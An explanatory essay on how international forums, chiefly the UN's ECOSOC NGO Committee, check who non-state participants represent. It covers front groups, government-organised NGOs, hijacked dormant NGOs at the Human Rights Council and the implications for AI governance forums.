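# Verifying Who Non-State Participants Represent in AI Governance Forums

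## What it means to represent someone in an international forum

Representing someone in an international forum means speaking there for people who are absent. Governments speak for their citizens. In many forums, companies, trade associations, campaign groups and academics also speak, though nobody outside their own ranks elected them. A forum in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, with or without equal say, is called a multistakeholder forum. Some international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) follow this model, which has been used for longer in fields such as internet policy. All such forums have to decide which organisations to admit. Accreditation is the term for both that decision and the rights that come with it.

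### Why forums admit outsiders, and what they grant

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) admits non-governmental organisations (NGOs) under Article 71 of the UN Charter. It does so to obtain expert information or advice and to hear from organisations that "represent important elements of public opinion", according to its Resolution 1996/31 (ECOSOC, 1996). These two purposes call for different credentials. An engineer who explains to delegates how a safety test works needs to know the subject but doesn't need a mandate, whereas a union officer who tells them that nurses oppose a piece of software needs a mandate from nurses.

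Forums also gain standing when more groups take part. Laura Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017) describes how the European Union, criticised for its "democratic deficit", brought NGOs into its decision-making to strengthen its legitimacy, but had no guiding criteria for judging them.

Outsiders can check governments too. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Jennifer Rubenstein, 2014) describes how Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs challenged the official coverage figures for Ghana's national health insurance scheme in 2011. The insurance authority's figures implied that 62% of Ghanaians were covered, but the NGOs thought the true share could be as low as 18%. The authority attacked their report as sloppy, then changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower estimate.

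The rights that come with accreditation vary considerably. Under ECOSOC's rules, NGOs in the two upper classes of consultative status ("general" and "special") may sit as observers at public meetings. ECOSOC circulates their written statements in full, up to 2,000 words for general status and 500 for special. Some may address the Council. NGOs with general status can also ask for an item to be put on the agenda and may introduce it if the Council takes it up. None of these NGOs can vote, and ECOSOC distinguishes consulting an NGO from letting it participate as a state does.

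Other forums give outsiders seats on the committees that draft texts or choose the programme, and a few give them votes. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), workers' and employers' delegates vote alongside governments. The ILO constitution requires each government to choose those delegates in agreement with the organisations "most representative" of employers or workers in its country. The annual conference examines their credentials and can reject a delegate. The global union federation IndustriALL (2026) reported that the conference's credentials committee faced questions in June 2026 about the legitimacy of the official Belarusian delegation, and that dozens of Belarusian union leaders were still in prison.

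### Four questions about a participant

A forum that wants to know whom it has admitted can ask four things.

- Existence: is the organisation real and active? A letterhead with no staff, meetings or work behind it fails.
- Authority: may this person speak for it? A former officer who still uses the badge fails.
- Backing: who funds and directs it? A shopkeepers' league that conceals its main sponsor fails.
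- Constituency: whom does it speak for, and did they agree? A federation that lists firms as members without asking them fails.

No source of money is wrong in itself, so a group meets the backing requirement when the forum knows who funds the group and who makes its decisions.

The four questions are independent, so an organisation can pass any three and fail the fourth. A farmers' union may have clean accounts, a properly elected president and thousands of willing members, but have done nothing for five years. An active, self-financing union may find that someone it never appointed has taken its seat. A patients' association whose members share its views may leave a drug company's grant out of its application. A charity with published accounts and a properly appointed spokesperson may speak for refugees who have never heard of it.

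The easier checks, on whether a group exists and whether its staff can speak for it, can reveal little about whom it represents, as a case in California shows. In 2025 Google emailed small business owners to warn that a privacy bill, AB 566, would hurt their ability to advertise online, though it had taken no public position on the bill. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that the accompanying petition bore the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which Google backs financially. The bill's author learned of Google's emails from a reporter. The council would presumably have passed both checks, but doubts about its constituency had arisen three years earlier, when Politico contacted companies on its membership list. Summing up the coverage, Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform* (2022) described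 the council as apparently "partially or entirely contrived".

### How someone can represent people who never elected them

The constituency question is the hardest of the four, since it assumes that an unelected body can represent anyone. Much political theory treated representation as a product of elections. Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) instead treats it as a claim that someone makes and others accept or refuse. In his five-part scheme, a maker presents to an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent. In one of his examples, anti-globalisation demonstrators in Genoa (the makers) present themselves and their movements (the subject) to western governments (the audience) as standing for the oppressed and downtrodden (the object).

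Saward distinguishes the object, a depiction of some people, from the referent, the people themselves, because somebody always chooses what the depiction includes. A lobbyist might tell a drafting committee that small firms dread the cost of compliance. Another could say that small firms want strict rules for their larger rivals, and find firms that fit that description too.

People who recognise themselves in a claim can dispute it, which Saward calls "reading back". But a claim can also silence them by replacing their voice with the speaker's. Something like this happened to the Ghanaian NGOs, although Oxfam describes its work with them as a partnership. Rubenstein notes that the World Bank, in its response, repeatedly called the joint publication "the Oxfam report" and largely ignored the three local groups that had helped to commission it. Reading back is harder in an international forum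 than in a town meeting because the people a claim describes usually do not hear it.

Montanaro asks when people or groups who claim to speak for others without being elected or holding public office count as representatives, and when they count as democratic ones. She calls them "self-appointed representatives". On her account, they become representatives once the relevant decision-makers accept them as such, whatever their qualifications. The World Bank included Oxfam in its debt relief discussions as a representative of the world's poor, so Oxfam was one for the purpose of those discussions. A forum that accredits a group as the voice of some public therefore helps make it a representative, because the forum is the audience that accepts the group's claim.

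For Montanaro, whether the relationship is democratic depends on two groups. The claimed constituency is the people the speaker claims to represent, and the authorising constituency is the people who can approve the speaker's conduct and demand an account of it. Her example is the musician Bono, who claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease but looks for authorisation to the members of his organisation, ONE, which claimed more than 7 million members in 2016. If few of those members are among the people he speaks for, his advocacy may still help those people, but they have no control over it. Montanaro warns that a self-appointed representative's sense of duty can shift towards those who pay. She gives this as a reason to hold such bodies to the standards of representation, since otherwise they would answer only to members, boards and donors.

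Saward (2016) argues in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* that a claim to represent people gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency continues to accept it, under conditions open enough for people to refuse. Observers can learn much more from low acceptance in an open society than from high apparent acceptance where dissent is dangerous.

### "Who elected Oxfam?"

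In 2000 The Economist raised the standard objection to campaign groups, in a question that Montanaro later used as a title. It complained that the groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative", while governments at least answer to voters. The complaint has substance. Rubenstein quotes the writer Michael Edwards, who said that if the NGOs protesting against trade talks in Seattle turned out to be wrong, farmers who had never heard of them would suffer.

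Montanaro's answer starts from a principle in her earlier thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* (2010), that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it. Elections do this poorly across borders, because people cannot vote in another country whose policy harms them. Even at home, they have a single vote to express their opinions on every subject. Elections are also valuable because they provide authorisation and accountability, which other arrangements can provide too. Karin Fossheim (2022), in *How can non-elected representatives secure democratic representation?*, found that the three groups in her research mostly shared this view. They looked for continuing contact between representatives and constituents, several possible sources of authorisation, and accountability through discussion, and did not consider the power to punish essential.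 This is evidence of what people involved in such arrangements consider sufficient, but not of how often the contact takes place.

So the answer to The Economist holds only for a group whose constituents can approve or disown it, not for one that has merely named its constituents.

Some theorists want more than acceptance. Severs (2010), in *Representation as claims-making*, objected that focusing on how claims are performed risks neglecting responsiveness, meaning whether representatives act on what the represented want. Samantha Besson and José Luis Martí, in *No International Democratic Representation without Institution*, deny that legitimacy reduces to popular acceptability. They require that the people subject to a rule confer the power to make it and keep effective control over those who use that power. Most international organisations do badly by this standard because they usually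 admit participants without considering their representative credentials or whether governments already represent the same people there. Besson and Martí count the ILO among the rare exceptions. These theorists disagree with Saward, but a forum checking an applicant would need much the same evidence under either theory, namely some sign from the constituents themselves.

Rubenstein thinks international NGOs should be judged by whether they misuse their power, not by how well they represent people. Most of them deny that they represent anyone. In one survey she cites, fewer than 10% claimed to be "speaking for" people or NGOs in poorer countries. Much of their work is supplying information or pressing elected politicians to keep their promises, rather than representing people. In her view, they are often second-best representatives who ought to make way for local ones. Her argument is a good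 reason not to demand a membership roll from every expert, but a weaker reason to stop asking whom speakers represent. Rubenstein herself recognizes that if denials were taken at face value, an NGO could say anything it liked about what a group wants and escape the charge of representing it badly. A workable rule for a forum is to ask whom a speaker represents whenever the speaker reports what some group wants or needs, even if the speaker doesn't use the word "represent".

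### Front groups, GONGOs, thin associations and open sponsorship

Rubenstein's concern with power is relevant to agenda capture, the harm that checks on participants are meant to prevent. Agenda capture occurs when a narrow interest gains lasting control over what a forum discusses, who speaks or what its texts say, and it does not require deceit. Two well-known campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped to write Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made companies trace minerals that might come from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Academics and activists had warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, which Enough disputes. She also reports that the two groups helped to shape the list of speakers when the US Securities and Exchange Commission held a public discussion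 of the detailed rules. Enough says that it had no part in the event. If Rubenstein is right, organisations that hid nothing about themselves influenced both the text and the list of people who could criticise it.

Four kinds of organisation can capture an agenda in different ways. One is the front group, which presents itself as independent while another party, usually its funder, secretly directs it. A company can use one to speak both under its own name and as, say, a coalition of parents or shopkeepers, so that delegates looking for a compromise count one interest as two. The legal scholar Melissa Durkee has traced how businesses reach the UN through NGOs, and experimenters have tested how people respond to front groups.

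A government-organised NGO, or GONGO, is a body registered as an NGO but run or mainly funded by a state. The state already has a seat in the forum, and through its GONGO it can also use up speaking time set aside for its critics and have its record praised from the civil society benches. Government money does not prove that a body is a GONGO in this sense, but it can damage an honest body. Saward cites Sarah Maddison's finding that a series of national Aboriginal bodies in Australia, though elected by Aboriginal voters, failed partly because the government had created and funded them.

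Thin associations are real organisations that claim to speak for a large group but have very few active members or one dominant funder. They benefit when a forum seeks balanced representation. ECOSOC wants the NGOs it admits to reflect the major viewpoints in each field, so an official with only one applicant from a neglected sector has an obvious reason to approve it. Once admitted, the association appears to represent the sector. It receives the invitations and comments on the drafts, and a rival that applies later has to explain why the sector needs a second representative.

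Openly sponsored groups, which name their funders, are common. Edward Walker (2014), in *Grassroots for Hire*, found that consultants working for corporations and interest groups sponsor much of today's mass participation in American politics, and that deceptive "astroturf" tactics, which pass off a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public support, often do not work. Open sponsors can still gain control of an agenda because their funded delegates can attend every drafting session, including late-night ones, after volunteers have gone home. Disclosure does not prevent this, but limits on seats or travel money for poorer groups might.

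Organisations do not always fit one label. The App Association, a Washington trade group, says it represents more than 5,000 app makers and device companies. More than half of its estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020 came from Apple, a fact missing from its website, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers* (2022). These figures show that Apple was its dominant funder, but calling the association a front group would also require knowing that Apple directs it.

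### An invented applicant

Suppose a "Global Alliance of Small AI Developers" applies to join a forum on AI. It has twelve members and one employee, and one large company pays 80% of its budget. The alliance has a valid registration and the employee has a letter from its board, so the alliance's existence and the employee's authority to speak for it are easy to verify.

Backing is harder to verify, because naming the company in the application would tell the forum who pays for the alliance but not who directs it. The forum would also have to learn who writes the alliance's positions, who picked the board, and whether the money would continue after a disagreement. The alliance's name implies a constituency of small developers all over the world, but its authorising constituency, in Montanaro's terms, is twelve firms and perhaps also the company, which could close the office by stopping its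 payments.

On these facts, the alliance is a thin association. It is also a front group if the company secretly directs it, or an openly sponsored group if the company's name is at the top of the alliance's home page. The twelve members may be sincere, and they may be the only small developers who found time to organise, in which case turning them away would leave the forum with no small developers. The certificate of registration and the letter from the board would look the same in all these cases.

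## How the UN accredits NGOs, and how businesses enter through them

At the UN, a body like the invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers would apply to ECOSOC for consultative status. Besides attending ECOSOC's own meetings, organisations with this status can get passes to UN buildings and talk to delegates in the corridors. As a rule, the UN also admits them to the conferences it convenes, including those that negotiate treaties. Other organisations have copied ECOSOC's accreditation rules. Durkee (2017), in *Astroturf Activism*, describes those of the World Health Organization (WHO) and of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, as nearly identical. A group that ECOSOC admits by mistake can therefore gain access to many other forums.

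### What an applicant has to show

ECOSOC set out the requirements in *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as Resolution 1996/31. The main ones match the four questions as follows.

| Requirement | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of existence, a headquarters and an executive officer | The applicant's declaration, with proof of the two years | Existence |
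| Authority to speak for its members | Proof, but only on request | Authority |
| Income mainly from affiliates or individual members | Accounts, with donors and amounts | Backing |
| A democratically adopted constitution, and members who control policy | A copy of the constitution | Constituency |
| Aims in keeping with the UN Charter, and a promise to support the UN's work | The applicant's account of its purposes | None of the four |

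All of this evidence comes from the applicant. UN staff screen the documents, but according to Durkee neither ECOSOC nor its Committee on NGOs, which recommends whom to admit, independently verifies them. For example, a constitution sets out how members control an organisation, but the UN does not check whether members actually vote.

An NGO that gets most of its money from sources other than its members can still qualify if it explains why and the Committee accepts the explanation. It may take government money if it declares it, and it may have members chosen by a government, provided that they don't interfere with the free expression of its views. The invented alliance could name the company that pays 80% of its budget and explain why it relies on that money. Or the company could join as a thirteenth member, and its payments would then arguably count as member contributions.

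The constituency requirement concerns only an organisation's own members. In Montanaro's terms, it covers the authorising constituency but not the claimed one. ECOSOC would therefore ask whether the twelve firms control the alliance, but not whether small developers elsewhere accept it as their representative. An applicant with recognised standing in its field doesn't need a "representative character". This exception suits expert bodies, which ECOSOC also wants to hear from.

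### The three classes and the Committee

ECOSOC places each NGO it admits in one of three classes. General status is for NGOs that are concerned with most of ECOSOC's work and have a large membership that broadly represents major segments of society in many countries. Greenpeace and Médecins Sans Frontières have it. Special status requires competence in a few of ECOSOC's fields and a reputation within them. Human Rights Watch and the American Bar Association hold this status. NGOs that might occasionally make a useful contribution, such as the Sierra Club, go on a list called the Roster.

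Only general status requires evidence of a broad constituency, and none of the 304 NGOs that the Committee recommended in 2026 entered that class. The total combines two counts by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that supports human rights defenders at the UN and monitors the Committee's sessions in person. *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* covers the January session, and *UN NGO Committee resumed session* covers the May session.

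The Committee has 19 member states, which ECOSOC elects by region for four-year terms. If the applicant is a national NGO, ECOSOC consults the government of its country and lets the NGO respond to any comments. At the meeting, the chair calls the applicants one by one. If no state speaks, the Committee recommends status, and ECOSOC makes the final decision. If a state has a question, UN staff send it to the NGO and the Committee holds the application, often until a later session.

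The questions can concern any of the four matters. On 19 May 2026, according to the automatically generated record on UN Transcripts, India asked the Ambedkar Association of North America how it managed its administration while reporting more spending than income, which is a question about backing. China asked the Arab Foundations Forum USA for its 2026 work plan, a question about existence, when the chair was midway through approving the application. An honest auditor might have asked either question, and each was enough to cause a delay.

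### Reports, suspension and withdrawal

NGOs with general or special status must send the Committee a brief report every four years on their activities, particularly their support for the UN's work. The reports are a check on whether NGOs are still active, but they again rely on the NGO's own account. Under a 2008 ECOSOC resolution, an NGO that misses the deadline first has its status suspended and later loses it, according to the summary Servare et Manere (2026) gave when it filed its own report.

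Far more NGOs lose their status over this paperwork than over any inquiry into their conduct. At the opening of the May 2026 session, UN Transcripts recorded 340 NGOs facing suspension and 148 facing withdrawal over missing reports, along with 56 reinstatements. By the close, the Committee had taken note of 521 of the 714 reports before it (UN Transcripts, 2026), so it can't have studied many of them closely.

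ECOSOC can also suspend an NGO for up to three years, or withdraw its status, on any of three specific grounds: a pattern of acts contrary to the UN Charter, including "unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts" against member states; proven influence from the proceeds of crime; and three years without a useful contribution to the UN's work. Hiding a sponsor is not among them, though the Committee could pursue it under a general provision on NGOs that don't meet the requirements. Anyone complaining about a front group has to rely on that provision, while a government that an NGO has criticised can use the specific ground about acts against states.

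### How businesses get in

Companies cannot obtain consultative status themselves. Durkee reads the funding rule as excluding anything organised for profit. Nonprofit associations of companies can obtain that status, and the International Chamber of Commerce was one of the first bodies ECOSOC accredited, in 1946.

To find out who else had gained accreditation, Durkee searched ECOSOC's online database, whose entries come mainly from the NGOs' applications. She investigated the people and companies named there and wrote case studies, adding evidence from litigation, journalism and business journals. In September 2016, 458 of about 4,600 accredited bodies, roughly 10%, had selected "business and industry" as a field of expertise. Only three of the 458 described themselves as private-sector organisations.

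The figure of 458 is an uncertain measure of business influence. As Durkee points out, it leaves out groups that don't acknowledge a business focus. But it may include charities that train small traders, because the entry records a group's field of activity, not its sponsor.

Businesses enter most visibly through trade associations. The World Coal Association told ECOSOC that it wanted policymakers to appreciate coal's "positive role" in addressing global warming and poverty. The National Association of Home Builders of the United States mentioned both affordable housing for all and its members' business performance. These descriptions are flattering, but the associations' names make clear that neither is a neutral charity. Such an association can pass all four tests unless a few large members control what it says on behalf of the rest.

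Some companies got in directly, against the rules. Freann Financial Services Limited, which received special status in 2013, offered lease and hire-purchase finance and reported income from selling products and services. The United States Sustainable Development Corporation, which received it in 2015, was a for-profit company in Virginia funded by consulting and research fees. Durkee found no comment on the corporation's application in the report of the session that approved it. The Committee missed the two firms' for-profit status, although both had apparently declared it. They had called themselves "private sector", and the database listed their sources of income.

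In the least visible method, which Durkee's title refers to, a company creates a public-interest group or captures an existing one. Her best evidence comes from tobacco companies, whose internal files became public through lawsuits in the United States. In 2000 a WHO expert committee reported that the companies had funded and directed the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to speak for farmers. A 1988 industry memo had proposed that it serve as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO".

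Durkee's evidence is weaker for ordinary charities, and she concedes that tracing this method takes "inferential leaps". She cites Fairouz El Tom's 2013 review of 100 leading NGOs, 40 of which had ECOSOC status. More than half of the 100 had a board member with ties to the tobacco industry, and similar shares had ties to the arms and finance industries. The review counted board members affiliated with companies that only invested in these industries or provided services to them, so the ties are weak evidence of who decides what an NGO says. Durkee also treats the partnership between CARE International, an anti-poverty charity, and the agricultural company Cargill as an example of how a charity can advance a company's agenda at the UN, but she offers no evidence that Cargill influences CARE's positions.

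### Would it help to let companies in?

Durkee blames the rules for much of this. ECOSOC inherited the distinction between companies and their associations from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In the League's day few companies operated across borders, so it was practical for them to speak through associations. By 1996, when ECOSOC last rewrote the rules, multinational companies were far larger and more numerous, but the governments involved were concerned mainly with admitting more NGOs from developing countries. Companies must therefore work through an NGO, find some other channel or keep quiet. As early as 1992, Robert Fri advised companies to consider taking part in UN activities by sponsoring or partnering with NGOs.

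In her view, the ban harms the UN because officials hear business opinions without knowing whose they are, and lose expertise that companies could have offered openly. The low bar for admission means less work for the Committee, but the people who draft treaties must find out for themselves which NGOs speak for businesses.

This explains the trade associations and the finance company better than it explains the front groups. The tobacco companies wanted credibility as well as access. According to the 1988 memo, the growers' association was valuable for its "integrity and independence", which no accreditation could have given a cigarette maker. In the Californian case, Google could have opposed the privacy bill under its own name, but the petition carried the name of a small business council. Companies with a similar motive would probably keep using front groups even if the UN admitted them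 directly.

One of Durkee's two proposed reforms would give companies a formal channel of their own. The UN would get their expertise directly, could regulate how they took part, and would have their views on record under their own names. She lists several objections:

- Companies could drown out other voices, especially as they already lobby governments at home.
- They could keep their front groups as well and so be heard twice.
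- Their presence could make the UN look corrupt.
- The need to work through nonprofits may moderate what companies ask for, although she notes that there is too little data to tell.

She expects good regulation to reduce most of these problems. But to stop a company from being heard twice, regulators would have to detect its front groups, and the difficulty of detecting them prompted the reform.

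Her other proposal is to require NGOs to disclose business ties in their applications and periodic reports, and to have ECOSOC publish more of these documents in a searchable database. Treaty drafters and rival NGOs could then do the checking that the Committee has no time for. This is cheaper, and it doesn't require the UN to welcome companies. However, it relies on truthful answers from the groups with the most to hide, and on someone reading them, which doesn't seem to have happened with the company from Virginia. It could also hurt honest groups, because governments, including those on the Committee, could use an NGO's public donor list to try to cut off its funding.

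### Vetting as a way to keep groups out

The danger to honest groups is real because some governments already use the Committee's questions to keep NGOs out. The table shows how applicants fared at five recent sessions. The 2024 figures come from ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024) and its report on the regular session (2024). The 2025 and 2026 figures come from ISHR.

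| Session | Applications | Deferred from earlier sessions | Recommended | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 508 | 294 | 132 | 26% |
| Mid-2024 | 476 | 344 | 103 | 22% |
| Mid-2025 | 614 | 356 | 170 | 28% |
| Early 2026 | 618 | 381 | 214 | 35% |
| May 2026 | 463 | 361 | 90 | 19% |

Overall recommendation rates combine very different rates for new applicants and those already in the queue. In May 2026 the Committee recommended 71 of 102 new applicants (70%) but only 19 of the 361 it had deferred before (5%), which ISHR called a record low. Some difference is expected because weak applications attract questions and some applicants give up. The Committee closed 49 applications in May because the NGOs had stopped replying. But ISHR found that two of the 49 had applied nearly a decade earlier and had kept answering for more than eight years.

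A few states ask most of the questions. *The UN NGO Committee*, published in CIVICUS Lens by a global alliance of civil society groups, counted 647 questions to applicants in January 2026, almost half of them from China, India and Pakistan. ISHR reported that their share passed 50% in May. Democracies do this too. At the mid-2025 session the United States accounted for nearly half of all deferrals and China for almost a third, ISHR reported, yet the United States asked no questions in January 2026. A change in the quality of applicants is very unlikely to explain that difference.

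The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years because of India's objections. It gained status in 2022, after its supporters took the case to ECOSOC itself. The case of a Philippine group, the Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group, is less clear. The Committee had repeatedly deferred its application since 2018 before recommending it in January 2026. The Philippines, which is not a member of the Committee, then alleged that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked, and the Committee sent another question. If the allegation is true, the Committee had asked questions for years without establishing whether the group legally existed.

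Delay is expensive for small NGOs, which can address the Committee only in person, in New York. In February 2026 the hour set aside for them to speak did not take place because the meeting ended early. In March the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs published an open letter, which 125 other organisations joined, asking the UN for quicker, fairer and more transparent reviews (*NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process*, 2026).

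Algeria made the fullest case for close scrutiny in a dispute over two NGOs that already had status. On 26 January 2026 it told the Committee that Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, was missing from Italy's register of NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the UN Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African human rights charter, of selling passes to UN buildings. Four days later Algeria called for Il Cenacolo to lose its status and for CIRAC to be suspended for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French, and Switzerland asked for time to have it translated. The Committee backed Algeria by 11 votes to 4 without waiting, ISHR reported.

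ECOSOC confirmed both decisions on 10 June. No state objected, although Switzerland and 35 others had just criticised the procedure in their *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment* (2026). They said the two NGOs had received no clear written reasons and the Committee had spent only a few hours on their replies. Resolution 1996/31 entitles an NGO to written reasons and a chance to respond.

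Algeria answered that consultative status "is not a blank check" but a privilege with obligations, according to UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026). It said that four days was the standard time for a reply, and that none of the states that later voted against had used that time to ask for clarification. It added that only Committee members had seen the full evidence, so observers were in no position to judge.

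Algeria is right that the UN cannot take NGOs on trust, as the case of the Virginia company shows. Four days should be enough for an NGO to prove that it is on a national register. But evidence that only the Committee's members can see will not persuade anyone else, particularly when the government that made the accusations also had a vote on them. The allegation of political motives is the hardest to accept on that basis, because a government will often see an NGO that criticises its human rights record as politically motivated.

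The next Committee, whose term begins in 2027, will probably act much like the current one. ECOSOC elected it on 8 April 2026, when 20 candidates stood for 19 seats. Algeria and Pakistan are leaving, while China, India and the United States remain. CIVICUS rates civic space as closed or repressed in 13 of the 19 members. Democracy Without Borders' *Repressive states secure most seats on UN's NGO Committee* counted five members rated as free by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties.

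Maithili Pai of ISHR told CIVICUS Lens that applicants should be able to take part online and that states should ask only about the grounds in Resolution 1996/31. Limiting questions might not achieve much by itself, because India's question about expenditure would still be allowed. Pai would also give UN staff a larger role in assessing applications and might eventually let independent experts decide them. These changes would do more to separate the check from governments' interests, but the Committee's current members would have to agree to them. The UN would also have to pay for them, and in early 2026 the head of the office that serves the Committee warned that budget cuts might leave it unable to do even its current work.

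## Hijacked and government-run NGOs at the Human Rights Council

After ECOSOC grants an NGO consultative status, the UN rarely examines it again unless a government complains. The status lets NGOs speak at sessions of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, submit written statements and hold events alongside the sessions. A Brussels research group found that some accredited NGOs active at the Council had stopped working and then reappeared under new management. A consortium of journalists found that dozens had close ties to the Chinese state.

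### How defunct NGOs came back

In October 2019 the EU's disinformation task force reported that EP Today, which called itself a magazine for the European Parliament, was republishing news from the Russian outlet RT. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group, followed up with *Influencing Policymakers with Fake Media Outlets* (2019), which traced a network of pro-Indian websites to the Srivastava Group, a holding company in Delhi. *Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe et al., 2020), a larger EU DisinfoLab investigation, described an operation that had run since 2005, mainly to discredit Pakistan, and used more than 750 fake media outlets. It also tied ten UN-accredited NGOs directly to the Srivastava family. Newsweek Pakistan's list of the ten includes a peace commission, an environmental council, a pan-African science union and a committee of food canners.

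The network looked for accredited NGOs that had become inactive, set up websites in their names and sent delegates to Geneva. Because the NGOs were already accredited, the network didn't have to put them before the Committee on NGOs as new applicants. People can revive a dormant NGO honestly, but EU DisinfoLab called these revivals hijackings because the new managers dropped the NGOs' causes and, in at least two cases, used real people's names.

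One of those people was Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law who had chaired the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace. The commission won UN accreditation in 1975, fell inactive later that decade and reappeared in 2005. Sohn died in 2006, but the UN Human Rights Council's attendance list for March 2007 gives the commission's only delegate as "Mr. Louis SHON". The entry is very unlikely to refer to a stranger with a similar name, because someone also used the professor's name after his death to register a web domain, and the organisers of a 2011 event in Washington listed him as a participant. The attendance list doesn't show whether anyone attended as Sohn. In September 2007 the Council listed 15 delegates for the same commission.

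The Canners International Permanent Committee served the canning industry until it ceased to exist in 2007. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, its domain was registered on 10 January 2016, the same day as those of other accredited NGOs. Two months later, UN Geneva (2016) listed the committee as a speaker at the Council, along with three more of the ten NGOs. The revived committee mostly sent students living in Geneva to talk about Pakistan. According to EU DisinfoLab (2020), the Swiss newspaper Le Temps reported that students received 200 Swiss francs in cash for speaking at the Council and saw their speeches only minutes beforehand.

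The other stolen name belonged to the founder of the International Club for Peace Research, an African group that the network impersonated from 2009 to 2012. The United Nations could have exposed the impostors by asking the founder, who had worked there since 2000.

The network also lent speaking slots. In March 2019 United Schools International, one of the ten, gave its slot to Yoana Barakova, an analyst at the European Foundation for South Asian Studies, an Amsterdam think tank. She spoke about "atrocities committed by Pakistan", according to the BBC's *The dead professor and the vast pro-India disinformation campaign*. Barakova told the BBC that the two organisations were partners and that she was not responsible for the logistics. The investigators reported that unaccredited groups made several hundred pro-Indian speeches on behalf of accredited ones.

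The World Sindhi Congress, which campaigns for the Sindhi people of Pakistan, spoke at the UN under the name of the World Environment and Resources Council, one of the ten. News reports of opposition to a Pakistani dam then used the environmental council's name. Readers could easily have mistaken the Sindhi campaign's position for the judgement of environmentalists.

### How strong the evidence is

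Much of the proof came from website registrations, which record the buyer's contact details and a date. Many of the network's older registrations were public. The BBC reported that more than 400 domains had been bought through Ankit Srivastava's private email address or addresses belonging to his organisations. Many domains, including that of the South Asia Democratic Forum, a Brussels think tank, were registered with a Yahoo address containing the peace commission's initials.

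The canners' website also shared a server address with several Srivastava sites. This is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one server, but the shared email addresses and matching registration dates make it hard to dismiss as a coincidence. Postal addresses also helped a little. The network used virtual offices or gave false addresses, some of them to the UN.

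Domain records show who controls an NGO's website, but not who briefs its speakers. The evidence for that comes from the UN's lists, the students' accounts and the speeches themselves. One of the ten NGOs, the International Institute for Non-Aligned Studies, is openly linked to the Srivastava Group. Pramila Srivastava, who chairs the group, was the institute's delegate in March 2007.

Nobody has shown that India's government ran the network. EU DisinfoLab declined to attribute it to the intelligence services without further investigation. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such networks at the analytics company Graphika, noted that private operators had run large campaigns elsewhere. On this evidence, most of the ten were front groups rather than government-run NGOs. Their speeches may still have contained true complaints, and the investigators stressed that they were not judging Pakistan's human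 rights record.

### The replies, and what the UN did

Ankit Srivastava did not reply to the BBC, and staff at the company's Delhi offices would not answer questions. India's foreign ministry denied responsibility and Pakistan rejected the denial, according to Geo News' *Pakistan slams India's bid to deny responsibility for disinformation campaign*.

Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament, sent a reply with the South Asia Democratic Forum and ARCHumankind, which EU DisinfoLab published with the report. Casaca said that parts of the report were unsubstantiated and suggested there was a hidden agenda behind it. EU DisinfoLab reworded two sentences and updated a footnote, but stood by the rest. It noted that Casaca had not contested that the think tank's domain was registered from the Yahoo address.

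South Asia Democratic Forum returned to the subject in March 2021 with *Disinformation in the name of the ‘fight against disinformation’* (2021), which objected that the investigators had not quoted any of the think tank's work. Most of the paper attacks EU DisinfoLab's record, particularly its 2018 claims about Russian-leaning accounts and a French political scandal, and its main reference is a blog it calls avowedly pro-Russian. If the criticism is fair, it is a reason to check EU DisinfoLab's findings, and anyone can check the attendance lists independently. The think tank was not among the ten accredited NGOs, so its defence has little bearing on the evidence about them.

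Rolando Gomez, a spokesperson for the Council, told the BBC that NGOs could decide who used their slots and that "there are no rules stating that an NGO must speak to specific issues." He added that such rules would infringe NGOs' freedom of speech. This is a good answer to the complaint that canners should not discuss Pakistan, since a real canners' association might care about human rights, but it doesn't address the complaint that the association no longer existed.

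Alexandre Alaphilippe, EU DisinfoLab's executive director, said there had been "no official communication, no sanction, nothing" after the 2019 report. Nine of the ten NGOs were still speaking regularly at the Council in December 2020. Withdrawing their status would normally require a recommendation from the Committee on NGOs, where India has a seat.

### Counting China's GONGOs

ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, published *China Targets* in April 2025 with 42 media partners. Most of the project concerns pressure on the Chinese government's critics abroad. One part examines the 106 accredited NGOs that the UN's database lists under China, including those based in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The reporters did not ask whether these groups existed, but how independent they were. They classed a group as a GONGO if it met at least one of three criteria:

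- Most of its funding came from the Chinese government.
- A current government or Communist Party official held a leading post in it.
- It made pro-China statements at the UN.

Of the 106 groups, 59 met at least one criterion and 28 met at least two. At least 46 had an official in a leading post, so at most 13 can have been classified on their statements alone. Ten received more than half of their money from the state.

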